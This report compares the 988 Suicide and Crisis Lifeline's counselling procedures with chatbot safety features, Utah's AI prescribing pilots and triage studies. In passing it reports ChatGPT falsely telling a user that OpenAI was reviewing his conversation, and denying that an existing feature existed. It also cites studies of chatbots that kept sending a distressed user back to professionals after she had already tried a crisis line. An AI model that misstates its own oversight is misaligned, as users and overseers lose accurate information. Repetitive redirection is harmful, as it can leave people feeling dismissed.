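The US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline is a national network of local centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets minimum rules for every centre, and a companion guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, explains how to apply them.

Counsellors must ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can choose their own words. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat. The answer about self-harm shows whether it is safe to keep talking. Asking about the past few days gives someone who can't yet discuss the present an easier place to start.

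If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor asks about their desire to die, intent to act, capability of acting, and buffers, meaning whatever protects them. Staff consider someone at imminent risk if they believe the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts. Wanting to die is not enough by itself. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* puts a caller who has a plan but no immediate intentions at moderate risk, the middle of three levels.

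Suppose a man texts the lifeline after losing his job. He has thought about suicide since the weekend but hasn't harmed himself, doesn't intend to act tonight and would be willing to ring his sister. The counsellor would agree a safety plan with him rather than send an ambulance. The plan, ideally written down, would cover his warning signs, ways of coping, the people and professionals he can contact, and how to make his surroundings safer. The counsellor would also offer to follow up.

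If he were at imminent risk, the counsellor would look for the least invasive step that could keep him safe, such as having his sister come over or a mobile crisis team visit. The policy requires the counsellor to call emergency services without his consent if he can't or won't help to secure his own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress, and otherwise forbids it.

A supervisor must be available at all hours, and ideally approves a call to emergency services before the counsellor makes it. A supervisor also reviews every case in which the centre sent emergency services, preferably within 72 hours, and considers whether a gentler approach would have worked.

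The 988 Lifeline says fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. But about one in five adults worried that using 988 would bring the police or a forced hospital stay, according to a Pew survey cited by CBS News. Counsellors can't see a caller's exact location, so they may struggle to send help to someone who won't say where they are.

### Warm transfers and queues

The lifeline's guide describes a kind of warm transfer for calls from a worried friend. The counsellor can set up a three-way call with the friend and the person at risk, then assess that person directly. If the person is in treatment but can't or won't tell their therapist about the danger, the counsellor can arrange a call with the friend and the therapist instead, provided the friend agrees and has the therapist's details.

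After requesting emergency services, centres must also confirm that responders made contact with the person. If they can't confirm it, they must record what they did. Allan Brooks had no such check to protect him when ChatGPT told him that OpenAI was reviewing his conversation.

Crisis Text Line, a separate American charity, uses machine learning to order its queue, while trained volunteers handle the conversations by text. Its software estimates risk from people's first messages and moves those who seem to be in most danger to the front, as a hospital emergency department does.

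A classifier's mistakes do less harm here than in ChatGPT's monitoring. If the classifier underestimates someone's danger, that person waits longer but can still reach a volunteer. If ChatGPT's monitoring misses someone, no human looks at the conversation.

Crisis Text Line also shows how easily a crisis line can lose trust. It shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a for-profit spin-off that sold customer service software, and stopped in January 2022 after Politico reported the arrangement and critics objected.

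### Has 988 reduced suicides?

The three-digit number, 988, replaced a ten-digit one in July 2022, and the federal government spent more than $1.5 billion expanding the crisis centres and their workforce. In April 2026, Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and two colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* on the effect of these changes.

AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that researchers fitted a statistical model to death records from January 1999 until the 988 Lifeline's launch, projected the trend forward, and compared the projection with actual deaths up to December 2024. Among people aged 15 to 34, there were 35,529 suicides, 4,372 fewer than the 39,901 the model predicted. This is a difference of 11.0% (95% confidence interval, 8.7% to 13.1%).

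The result depends on the assumption that a long rise in the suicide rate would have continued. In this age group, the rate rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to around 15, according to Harvard's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026). A model based on years of increases will predict further increases, so the comparison credits 988 with the effects of anything else that reversed the trend.

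Patel and his colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The result held when they left the pandemic years out of the model. England, which made no comparable change to its crisis lines, saw no similar fall. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly. Among Americans aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicides were only 4.5% below the projection.

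They also compared states by how much their use of the lifeline had grown.

| | Rise in answered calls | Youth suicides compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the largest increases | 146.2% | 18.2% lower |
| Ten states with the smallest increases | 23.6% | 10.6% lower |

This is the study's best evidence that 988 helped, but it also suggests that something else contributed to the fall in deaths. Calls grew about six times as much in the first group, but deaths fell less than twice as much. In states where calls grew only modestly, deaths still fell almost as much as in the country as a whole.

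In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University who didn't work on the study, offers one explanation. States with a large rise in calls may also have invested more in other kinds of suicide prevention. Patel told Harvard that the effect looked slight across all ages and that the clear decline appeared only when the team split the data by age. The confidence interval is far enough from zero that the decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 11% shouldn't be applied to all ages.

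The lifeline has probably prevented some deaths, though the study can't show how many of the 4,372 were due to it. The study also can't separate the effect of the shorter number from that of the extra staff and money, or show that the counsellors' procedure made the difference. It gives AI companies a reason to send people to 988, but it doesn't show how many people call after a chatbot gives them the number.

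The connection between crisis lines and AI assistants is becoming more important. In a survey of adults under 50, Ueda-Ballmer found that far more named generative AI than the lifeline as a possible source of mental health support.

### Panels, parents and partners

The simplest product is a panel with a helpline number. ChatGPT shows Americans a box headed "Help is available" with the details for 988, and gives local helplines in other countries. Anthropic gets the listings for Claude's banner from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a verified directory covering more than 170 countries. A good directory prevents an assistant from giving out a number that no longer works, but the user still has to contact the helpline.

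A partnership could go further by connecting the user to a professional. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT. The safeguards OpenAI listed in May 2026 included helplines, suggestions to take a break and encouragement to contact other people, but no such network.

Alerts to other people are newer. OpenAI began alerting parents of distressed teenagers in September 2025, and Meta has since added a similar feature, according to TechYes. Trusted Contact, an equivalent for adults, followed in May 2026.

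### Trusted Contact, from detection to message

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, explains the process:

1. The user chooses one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address for them, preferably with a phone number.
2. That person accepts the invitation within a week. If they decline or don't answer, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else.
3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
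4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. Trained staff review the conversation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
6. If the staff share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT.

The user hears about the possible alert before any human reads the chat, and OpenAI says it won't send a conversation for review without this notice. Telling the user is honest and gives them a chance to speak to the contact first. It could also lead a frightened user to close the app or take back what they said.

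The message tells the contact that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in with the user. Leaving out the chat protects the user's privacy, but it also means the contact can't tell whether the user described a bad week last month or a plan for tonight. OpenAI warns that the feature isn't an emergency service. Even a review that takes less than an hour could be too slow for someone a 988 counsellor would consider at imminent risk.

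Still, the basic idea has a precedent in mental health care. The lifeline asks counsellors to find out whether a person at risk has a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which someone states, while well, how they want to be treated in a crisis. Trusted Contact lets people make one of these choices, whom to tell, without a lawyer.

### A feature few people may find

People can make that choice only if they know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes how the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked for the feature, Trusted Contact, in September. ChatGPT had never told her, her editor or several other users about it. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention it either.

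When Lim asked about the feature, ChatGPT said it couldn't see one and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself after Chatterjee objected. According to OpenAI's help page, users can ask ChatGPT about their trusted contact, but Lim seems to have been using voice mode, and the company told NPR that the feature doesn't work there yet.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone writes about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is late to start, because the contact has to accept an invitation before ChatGPT can alert them. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

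Setting it up may be easy once users find the right page. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried it and found the steps simple, though she thought they would be harder for someone very upset. Her charity had held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, and they wanted a way to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

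NPR's test involved only a few people, so it can't show how many users have missed the feature. OpenAI could settle that by publishing the number who have enrolled, but it told NPR only that adoption was good.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the limits of a referral

Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025, more than a year before Trusted Contact existed. NPR reported that she had confided in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry, in a conversation that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search was the cause.

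A referral relies on the user telling someone, which Rottenberg was avoiding. Advice to see a therapist would not have helped, because she already had one, who did not know what she had told ChatGPT.

ChatGPT might have made a more useful referral by asking whether her therapist knew about the suicidal thoughts and, if not, offering to help her write a few sentences to send before the next appointment. Writing to her therapist is a smaller step than phoning a stranger or telling her parents. She could still have said no, and nobody can know whether it would have saved her.

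Trusted Contact would have helped Rottenberg only if she had chosen someone. If she had chosen her best friend, the friend would have learned something new even from a message with no details. The friend could then have called 988, and a counsellor could have tried to bring Rottenberg into a three-way call.

But people who tell nobody may be the least likely to sign up. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who believes this has little reason to give a chatbot a friend's email address. Lockman also doubts that a bot can replace a trained clinician in working with a patient to identify the right person.

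That leaves alerts to people the user hasn't chosen, which can also do harm, and the conversation itself. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. If she is right, ChatGPT was recommending a crisis line while making it easier for Rottenberg to get by without one that day, and a better phone panel wouldn't have changed this.

### When OpenAI tells the police

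OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from self-harm, which it wasn't reporting to the police in 2025. That year it said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that the company might tell the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Al-Sibai reported in *Futurism* that many people were furious to learn that OpenAI was scanning their chats.

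A few months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, after a user whose account it had banned in June 2025 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to tell Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet the threshold.

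The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary told the Canadian government that after police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. She promised that OpenAI would improve that system, review the thresholds its automated monitoring uses, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to the police "several months" before O'Leary's letter, and probably before the attack, since she wrote the letter about two weeks after it. She says the company would have reported the June account under the new criteria. If it had re-examined recent bans when the criteria changed, the police might have learned of the account in time.

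*Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, is OpenAI's most recent detailed account of when it tells the police about a conversation. It does so when the conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the looser criteria that O'Leary described still apply.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so it's unclear how many of the people reported were dangerous or how many dangerous people went unreported. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations with users who fixate on violence. Ending a conversation may stop ChatGPT from making things worse, but it won't involve another person.

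Outsiders can't yet judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable, because they haven't seen the chats. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general says the company refused to give the province the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the attack (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

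OpenAI's old threshold for telling the police required credible and imminent planning, which resembles the lifeline's test for sending emergency services. But a counsellor who finds no imminent risk can still ask more questions, agree a plan and call back the next day. O'Leary describes reviewers who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They had no intermediate option, so a worrying case just below the threshold led to a ban, after which the company knew less about the user.

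### Which steps the products leave out

| Step | 988 counsellor | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about suicide | Asks everyone, early in the conversation | Looks for signs in what the user writes |
| Assess the danger | Questions the person about desire, intent, capability and buffers | Software flags the chat, and staff review it |
| Agree a safety plan | Works one out with the person | Encourages the user to seek support |
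| Involve someone else | Can hold a three-way conversation | Sends a short message to a parent or trusted contact |
| Call emergency services | Last resort, but then required | Encourages the user to call; OpenAI may tell police about threats to others |
| Check that help arrived | Required after sending emergency services | No published step |
| Follow up | Offers it as needed | No published step |

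ChatGPT can cover parts of the conversation a counsellor would have, if the user leads it there, and Claude's banner links to a safety planning tool. Neither is a procedure the company promises to follow every time.

The most important omission is a direct question about suicide. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of danger, but its reviewers have only what the user chose to write. A counsellor can find out in one message whether "I can't do this any more" is about quitting a job or ending a life. The lifeline asks everyone about suicide because they have contacted a suicide prevention service. That reason doesn't apply to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it more or less does once a user sounds hopeless. Asking at that point has very little downside, and the answer would give the reviewer clearer evidence.

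The products also leave nobody in charge of the case. A 988 counsellor who sends an ambulance has to find out whether it reached the person. In its message to the trusted contact, OpenAI says they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe, which is fair. But OpenAI doesn't describe checking whether the contact has read the message, and its reviewers don't take over the conversation. If the contact is asleep, the user still has no human helping them and may believe that help is coming.

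A direct transfer to a crisis line would fix much of this, but the lines would need more staff. Contacts with 988 rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, or about 125,000 a week. If even a tenth of the million or more ChatGPT users who show signs of possible suicidal planning each week reached 988 by warm transfer, its workload would roughly double, though many of those users live outside the United States. AJMC reports that funding is already too low to meet demand in nearly half of US states, so a company that added a direct-connect button would probably have to help pay for the staff.

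## When must a medical AI pass the patient to a clinician?

A 988 counsellor decides case by case whether to bring in someone else. In health care, lawmakers and regulators have made some of these decisions in advance, through three kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the human does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rule | California's AB 3030 | Answers if the patient gets in touch | Whether the patient knows they should |
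| Decision rule | California's SB 1120, Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Makes the judgement | What happens to people who can't get a human |
| Staged rule | Utah's prescribing pilots | Approves every case at first, then checks a sample | Whether the early cases resemble the later ones |

### A way to reach a human

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a human. In an online chat, the notice has to stay visible throughout. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, or written messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

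Suppose an AI system drafts a note telling a patient that her potassium is slightly high and can wait until her next visit. Unless a nurse reviews the draft, the clinic must include a notice telling the patient that AI wrote it and whom to call. This protects the patient poorly if the nurse approves drafts too quickly to read them properly, because the patient then gets neither a careful review nor the notice. Even a patient who gets the notice may not call, since the note has told her that nothing is urgent.

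AB 3030 covers health care providers, so it doesn't help someone who asks ChatGPT about a tight chest at home.

### Judgements reserved for a licensed human

Under California's SB 1120, only a qualified professional can decide to refuse, delay or cut back a patient's care on a health insurer's behalf. The insurer's software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances rather than rely only on data about groups of patients. A human makes the decision even if the patient never complains, which protects people who wouldn't have known to ask for one.

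Illinois went further in August 2025 by reserving therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists there can use AI for administrative work and for support such as keeping notes, but they can't let it talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois law stops a company from selling a chatbot as a therapist, but it has less effect on a general assistant that someone uses as one, as Sophie Rottenberg did with ChatGPT. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and a company could argue that its assistant qualifies. The law also doesn't provide a therapist for people who can't afford one or are on a waiting list, and it has no process for relaxing the rule if chatbots turn out to be good at some of a therapist's work.

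### Utah's first pilot: renewing prescriptions

Utah lets companies test medical AI under temporary agreements that waive some state rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies negotiate their safeguards with the state, so the conditions for handing a patient to a clinician can differ between products.

The first of these prescribing pilots lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft although the parties signed it in October 2025. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

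A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent. It then asks about the reason for the drug, how well it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. A case goes to a physician if:

- the database shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose
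- the request falls outside clinical guidelines or raises a safety concern
- the patient's answers conflict with other information
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug
- the case is more complex than a preset limit allows
- the patient asks for a physician, which they can do at any point
- the pharmacist has a concern about the renewal.

The pharmacist provides a useful check from outside the company. Doctronic has to label each renewal as coming from an AI system, so the pharmacist knows to look more carefully and can send the case back to a doctor. The patient's right to ask for a human is also broader than under AB 3030, because the agreement requires the option to appear throughout the process.

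The automatic criteria are much vaguer. The protocol refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" but doesn't give them, and it includes detection of clinical deterioration but doesn't list the symptoms that count. A reader couldn't tell whether a patient on blood pressure tablets who mentions dizziness would be passed to a doctor.

There is also a gap at the beginning, when the system can't identify the patient or read the prescription. It tells the patient that it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label and two days of heart medication left needs a clinician or a pharmacist instead.

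In the pilot, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before it takes effect, and every decision for the next 1,000 after it takes effect. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

### The medical board objects

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot, complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That answered the immediate safety worry, but not what should happen once physicians no longer review every refill.

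Eric Bressman also urged caution that month in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He accepted that refilling drugs for stable, chronic conditions can look like a modest step, but called Utah's approach a flawed playbook for regulating AI.

The best safety evidence so far is the state's own update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the system and its supervising clinicians had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The pilot was still in its first phase, so these results describe the system with a doctor checking every decision.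 The state had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

Another dispute concerns what the system knows about the patient. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's health record from their regular provider, and compared that access with the information doctors usually have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair because, according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. But several of the triggers depend on detecting a conflict, and if a patient forgets to mention a hospital stay, the system can't detect one unless it can see a record of the stay.

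### Acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit

On 5 October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue first prescriptions as well as refills. Its pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and only treatments applied to the skin. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes how patients give an AI system basic health information, including family history, and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The system maps the skin and recommends a treatment, and the patient then checks in every week. The system can select only from treatment pathways that Nolla has approved in advance. This is a strong safeguard, because a model that misjudges a case can still choose only an approved acne treatment,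 even if it is the wrong one for the patient.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

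Physicians therefore stop checking every prescription at the 500th patient if the 500 includes the first 100. If it doesn't, as KSL's account suggests, they stop at about the 600th.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves the safety protocol to Nolla's proposal, which is attached as a schedule. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL two of the criteria for sending patients to one of Nolla's clinicians: they aren't getting the results they want, or they need a drug that isn't topical. The clinicians are available by video or phone around the clock.

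Both criteria assume that the patient has acne. Treating something else as acne would be the more dangerous mistake, and a patient could spend weeks on a cream before poor results triggered a handoff. A rule that sends any unfamiliar mark or uncertain photo to a clinician straight away would handle this better than the weekly check-in. Fadul's goal of using AI to free dermatologists to treat melanoma is itself a reason to worry about such cases.

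| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system can prescribe | Renewals of common drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne, topical only |
| Physician approves in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | About 400 to 500 more patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
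| Patient's own complaint or request | Can ask for a physician at any point | Poor results lead to a clinician |

The two contracts also differ on responsibility. Utah agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI system handled, so the named prescriber may never have dealt with the patient. Doctronic's patients keep their right to sue. Nolla's contract also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm caused by the AI system's output. This gives Nolla a financial reason to send doubtful cases to a clinician even when no doctor is checking.

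### How much can 100 patients show?

Staged review is a sensible compromise between banning AI prescribing and trusting it outright, but the early stages cover few patients. If physicians find no serious mistakes among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none among 600, the upper limit falls to about 0.5%, and if they find none among Doctronic's 1,250, it falls to about 0.24%, or roughly one patient in 400.

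Those limits are probably good enough for acne cream, but they are less reassuring for Doctronic, which covers 191 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list includes psychiatric medications and birth control. It also includes blood thinners, where a missed interaction can cause serious bleeding. The trial is small and covers many kinds of drug, so only a handful of its 1,250 patients may be taking any particular one.

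Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. At that agreement rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. The rate doesn't show how serious those disagreements would be, because it counts a choice between two reasonable creams the same as a missed skin cancer.

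Later sampling has a different weakness, which is that it misses most harmful renewals. If Doctronic's system made 20 in a month, a 5% sample would be expected to include only one. Reviewers would learn more by checking every case that came close to a trigger and a smaller random sample of the rest. Utah did at least announce partnerships with third-party evaluators on the day Nolla launched, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* page.

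### When is a chatbot a medical device?

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permission before launch.

Under federal law, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA revised its guidance on two of the exceptions in January 2026. One covers general wellness products, such as an app that encourages exercise or helps people manage everyday stress. The other covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional make a decision. The health law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) notes that both documents explain the relevant definitions and regulations.

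The decision support exception applies only when a professional can check the basis for a recommendation, so it doesn't cover advice given directly to patients. A chatbot that tells a patient which disease they have and how to treat it could therefore count as a medical device, even if it might not when giving a clinician the same information.

Judging a product by its intended use is convenient for companies that make general assistants. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health, its service for medical questions, isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people ask it about their symptoms anyway. A company has a regulatory reason to describe its product as information, although the man with the tight chest needs the same advice whatever the company calls it. Nolla would find it harder to argue that its product only provides information, because its system selects a prescription treatment for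 a named condition.

The FDA's outside advisers discussed escalation in November 2025, at a meeting on mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency hadn't yet authorised any such device. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples was a chatbot therapist that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. Advisers wanted clinicians to stay involved, with a reliable way to detect suicidal thoughts and get the patient to human help. Their advice doesn't bind the FDA, and neither of the January documents sets a point at which a chatbot must hand over a patient.

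### Red flags come first

Nurses who advise patients by phone ask first about red flags, which are symptoms that require urgent care whatever the likely cause. If a patient has one, the nurse stops and sends them for urgent care. Nurses move on to milder explanations only if there are no red flags.

The rule works in one direction. A red flag raises the urgency, and reassuring details can't lower it again.

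Suppose a man has had a tight chest for an hour and wants an antacid. He says he ate a large curry, has had heartburn before and otherwise feels fine. His wife thinks it's indigestion. Britain's National Health Service tells people to call an ambulance for sudden chest pain that feels tight or heavy, or that lasts more than 15 minutes. He meets both descriptions, so a red-flag system would tell him to call an ambulance at once, before discussing antacids.

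An assistant that weighed all the evidence might correctly conclude that indigestion was the most likely cause and still give dangerous advice. If there is a 90% chance of indigestion, there is a 10% chance of something that could kill the patient, and the assistant can't tell which it is from a chat. He needed an examination and a heart tracing to find out, so the handoff would be justified even if he turned out to have indigestion.

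Fixed rules outside the language model suit red flags, as in the support agent that treated every stolen card as urgent. But a program that looks for "chest pain" will miss a man who writes that an elephant is sitting on him, so a model still has to interpret his words. A list of red flags will also miss some emergencies because the warning sign is a combination of symptoms. Thirst, vomiting and tiredness are each common, but together in someone with diabetes they may be signs of ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

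### Do health chatbots recognise an emergency?

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 60 short cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

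ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than patients needed in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients with ketoacidosis or approaching respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more urgent care than needed in about 65% of the non-urgent cases. Making the system more cautious in every case would therefore fix only the first kind of error, and would send even more people to a doctor unnecessarily.

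In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health described early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A system of fixed rules could have triggered a referral to a clinician based on that description.

When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in a borderline case, the odds that the recommendation would change rose nearly twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Red-flag rules prevent this mistake because a relative's opinion, such as a wife's view that the problem is indigestion, doesn't affect what happens next.

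ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was also unreliable. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared every time he described only his symptoms. When the researchers added normal lab results and left everything else unchanged, it appeared in none of 16 attempts. Normal lab results don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide. The banner should also appear more often when patients mention a specific method, but it appeared less often.

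OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people normally use the product. The format did differ from normal use, because the test made the model choose one of four urgency levels, whereas a real user can answer follow-up questions and read a full reply. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) describes a partial repeat of the study with five other leading models and 17 scenarios. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the prompts resembled ordinary patient messages, and every model recognised ketoacidosis every time.

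The repeat study makes the 52% figure seem less likely to apply to chatbots in general. So does the original design, because 16 versions of the same emergency are much less informative than 16 different emergencies. But the repeat didn't test ChatGPT Health, and it doesn't account for the relative's influence or the vanishing banner. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, so the error rates are a poor guide to the assistants people use in December 2026. The asthma case and the lab results are still worth including in any new test.

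### What people do with the advice

A patient can stay at home even when an AI model recognises an emergency. To study this, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial in which they gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Some participants used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Everyone then named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance.

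| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The AI models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an AI model did no better than the control group. Some left out important details, and others didn't pick the correct suggestion from among several wrong ones. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

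The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models, which included GPT-4o, were also old by the time the trial appeared. Better models should make fewer outright mistakes like the dark room advice, but unless they ask questions, they may still miss details that the user doesn't know are important.

That favours assistants that behave more like the nurse on the phone. When the man asks about antacids, the assistant should ask about anything that would change its advice, such as whether the pain is spreading to his arm, rather than wait for him to mention it. If his message already contains a red flag, the assistant should skip the questions. The instruction to call an ambulance should come first and on its own, because a man who hopes he has indigestion will pick it out of any list of possible causes.

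## When does insisting on a human make things worse?

The man with the tight chest loses very little if an assistant keeps telling him to call an ambulance. Insisting can cost more when a suicidal user has already said no to a crisis line. Critics make five main claims:

1. Users feel dismissed.
2. Often no suitable human is available.
3. The human decides no better than the machine.
4. The human can do harm.
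5. People who expect to be reported stop talking.

Most of the evidence comes from mental health, although the third claim applies just as much to loans and refunds.

### Do users feel dismissed?

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one per message. The therapists then graded 829 replies from one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b.

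The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. But only 14% of its replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and invitations became rarer as the client revealed more. By the seventh message, an invitation was 16% as likely as in the first. Judd and colleagues warn that this kind of withdrawal could make people feel abandoned and discourage them from seeking help. Their study can't show whether it does, because no one in distress read the replies.

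*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Some felt rejected by the safety messages. One woman told a chatbot that she had already called her local crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept sending her back to professionals.

The largest of these studies suggests that what a reply says first matters. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked 202 American adults with recent mental health problems to rank six replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources. Participants were split on immediately connecting the person to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% last.

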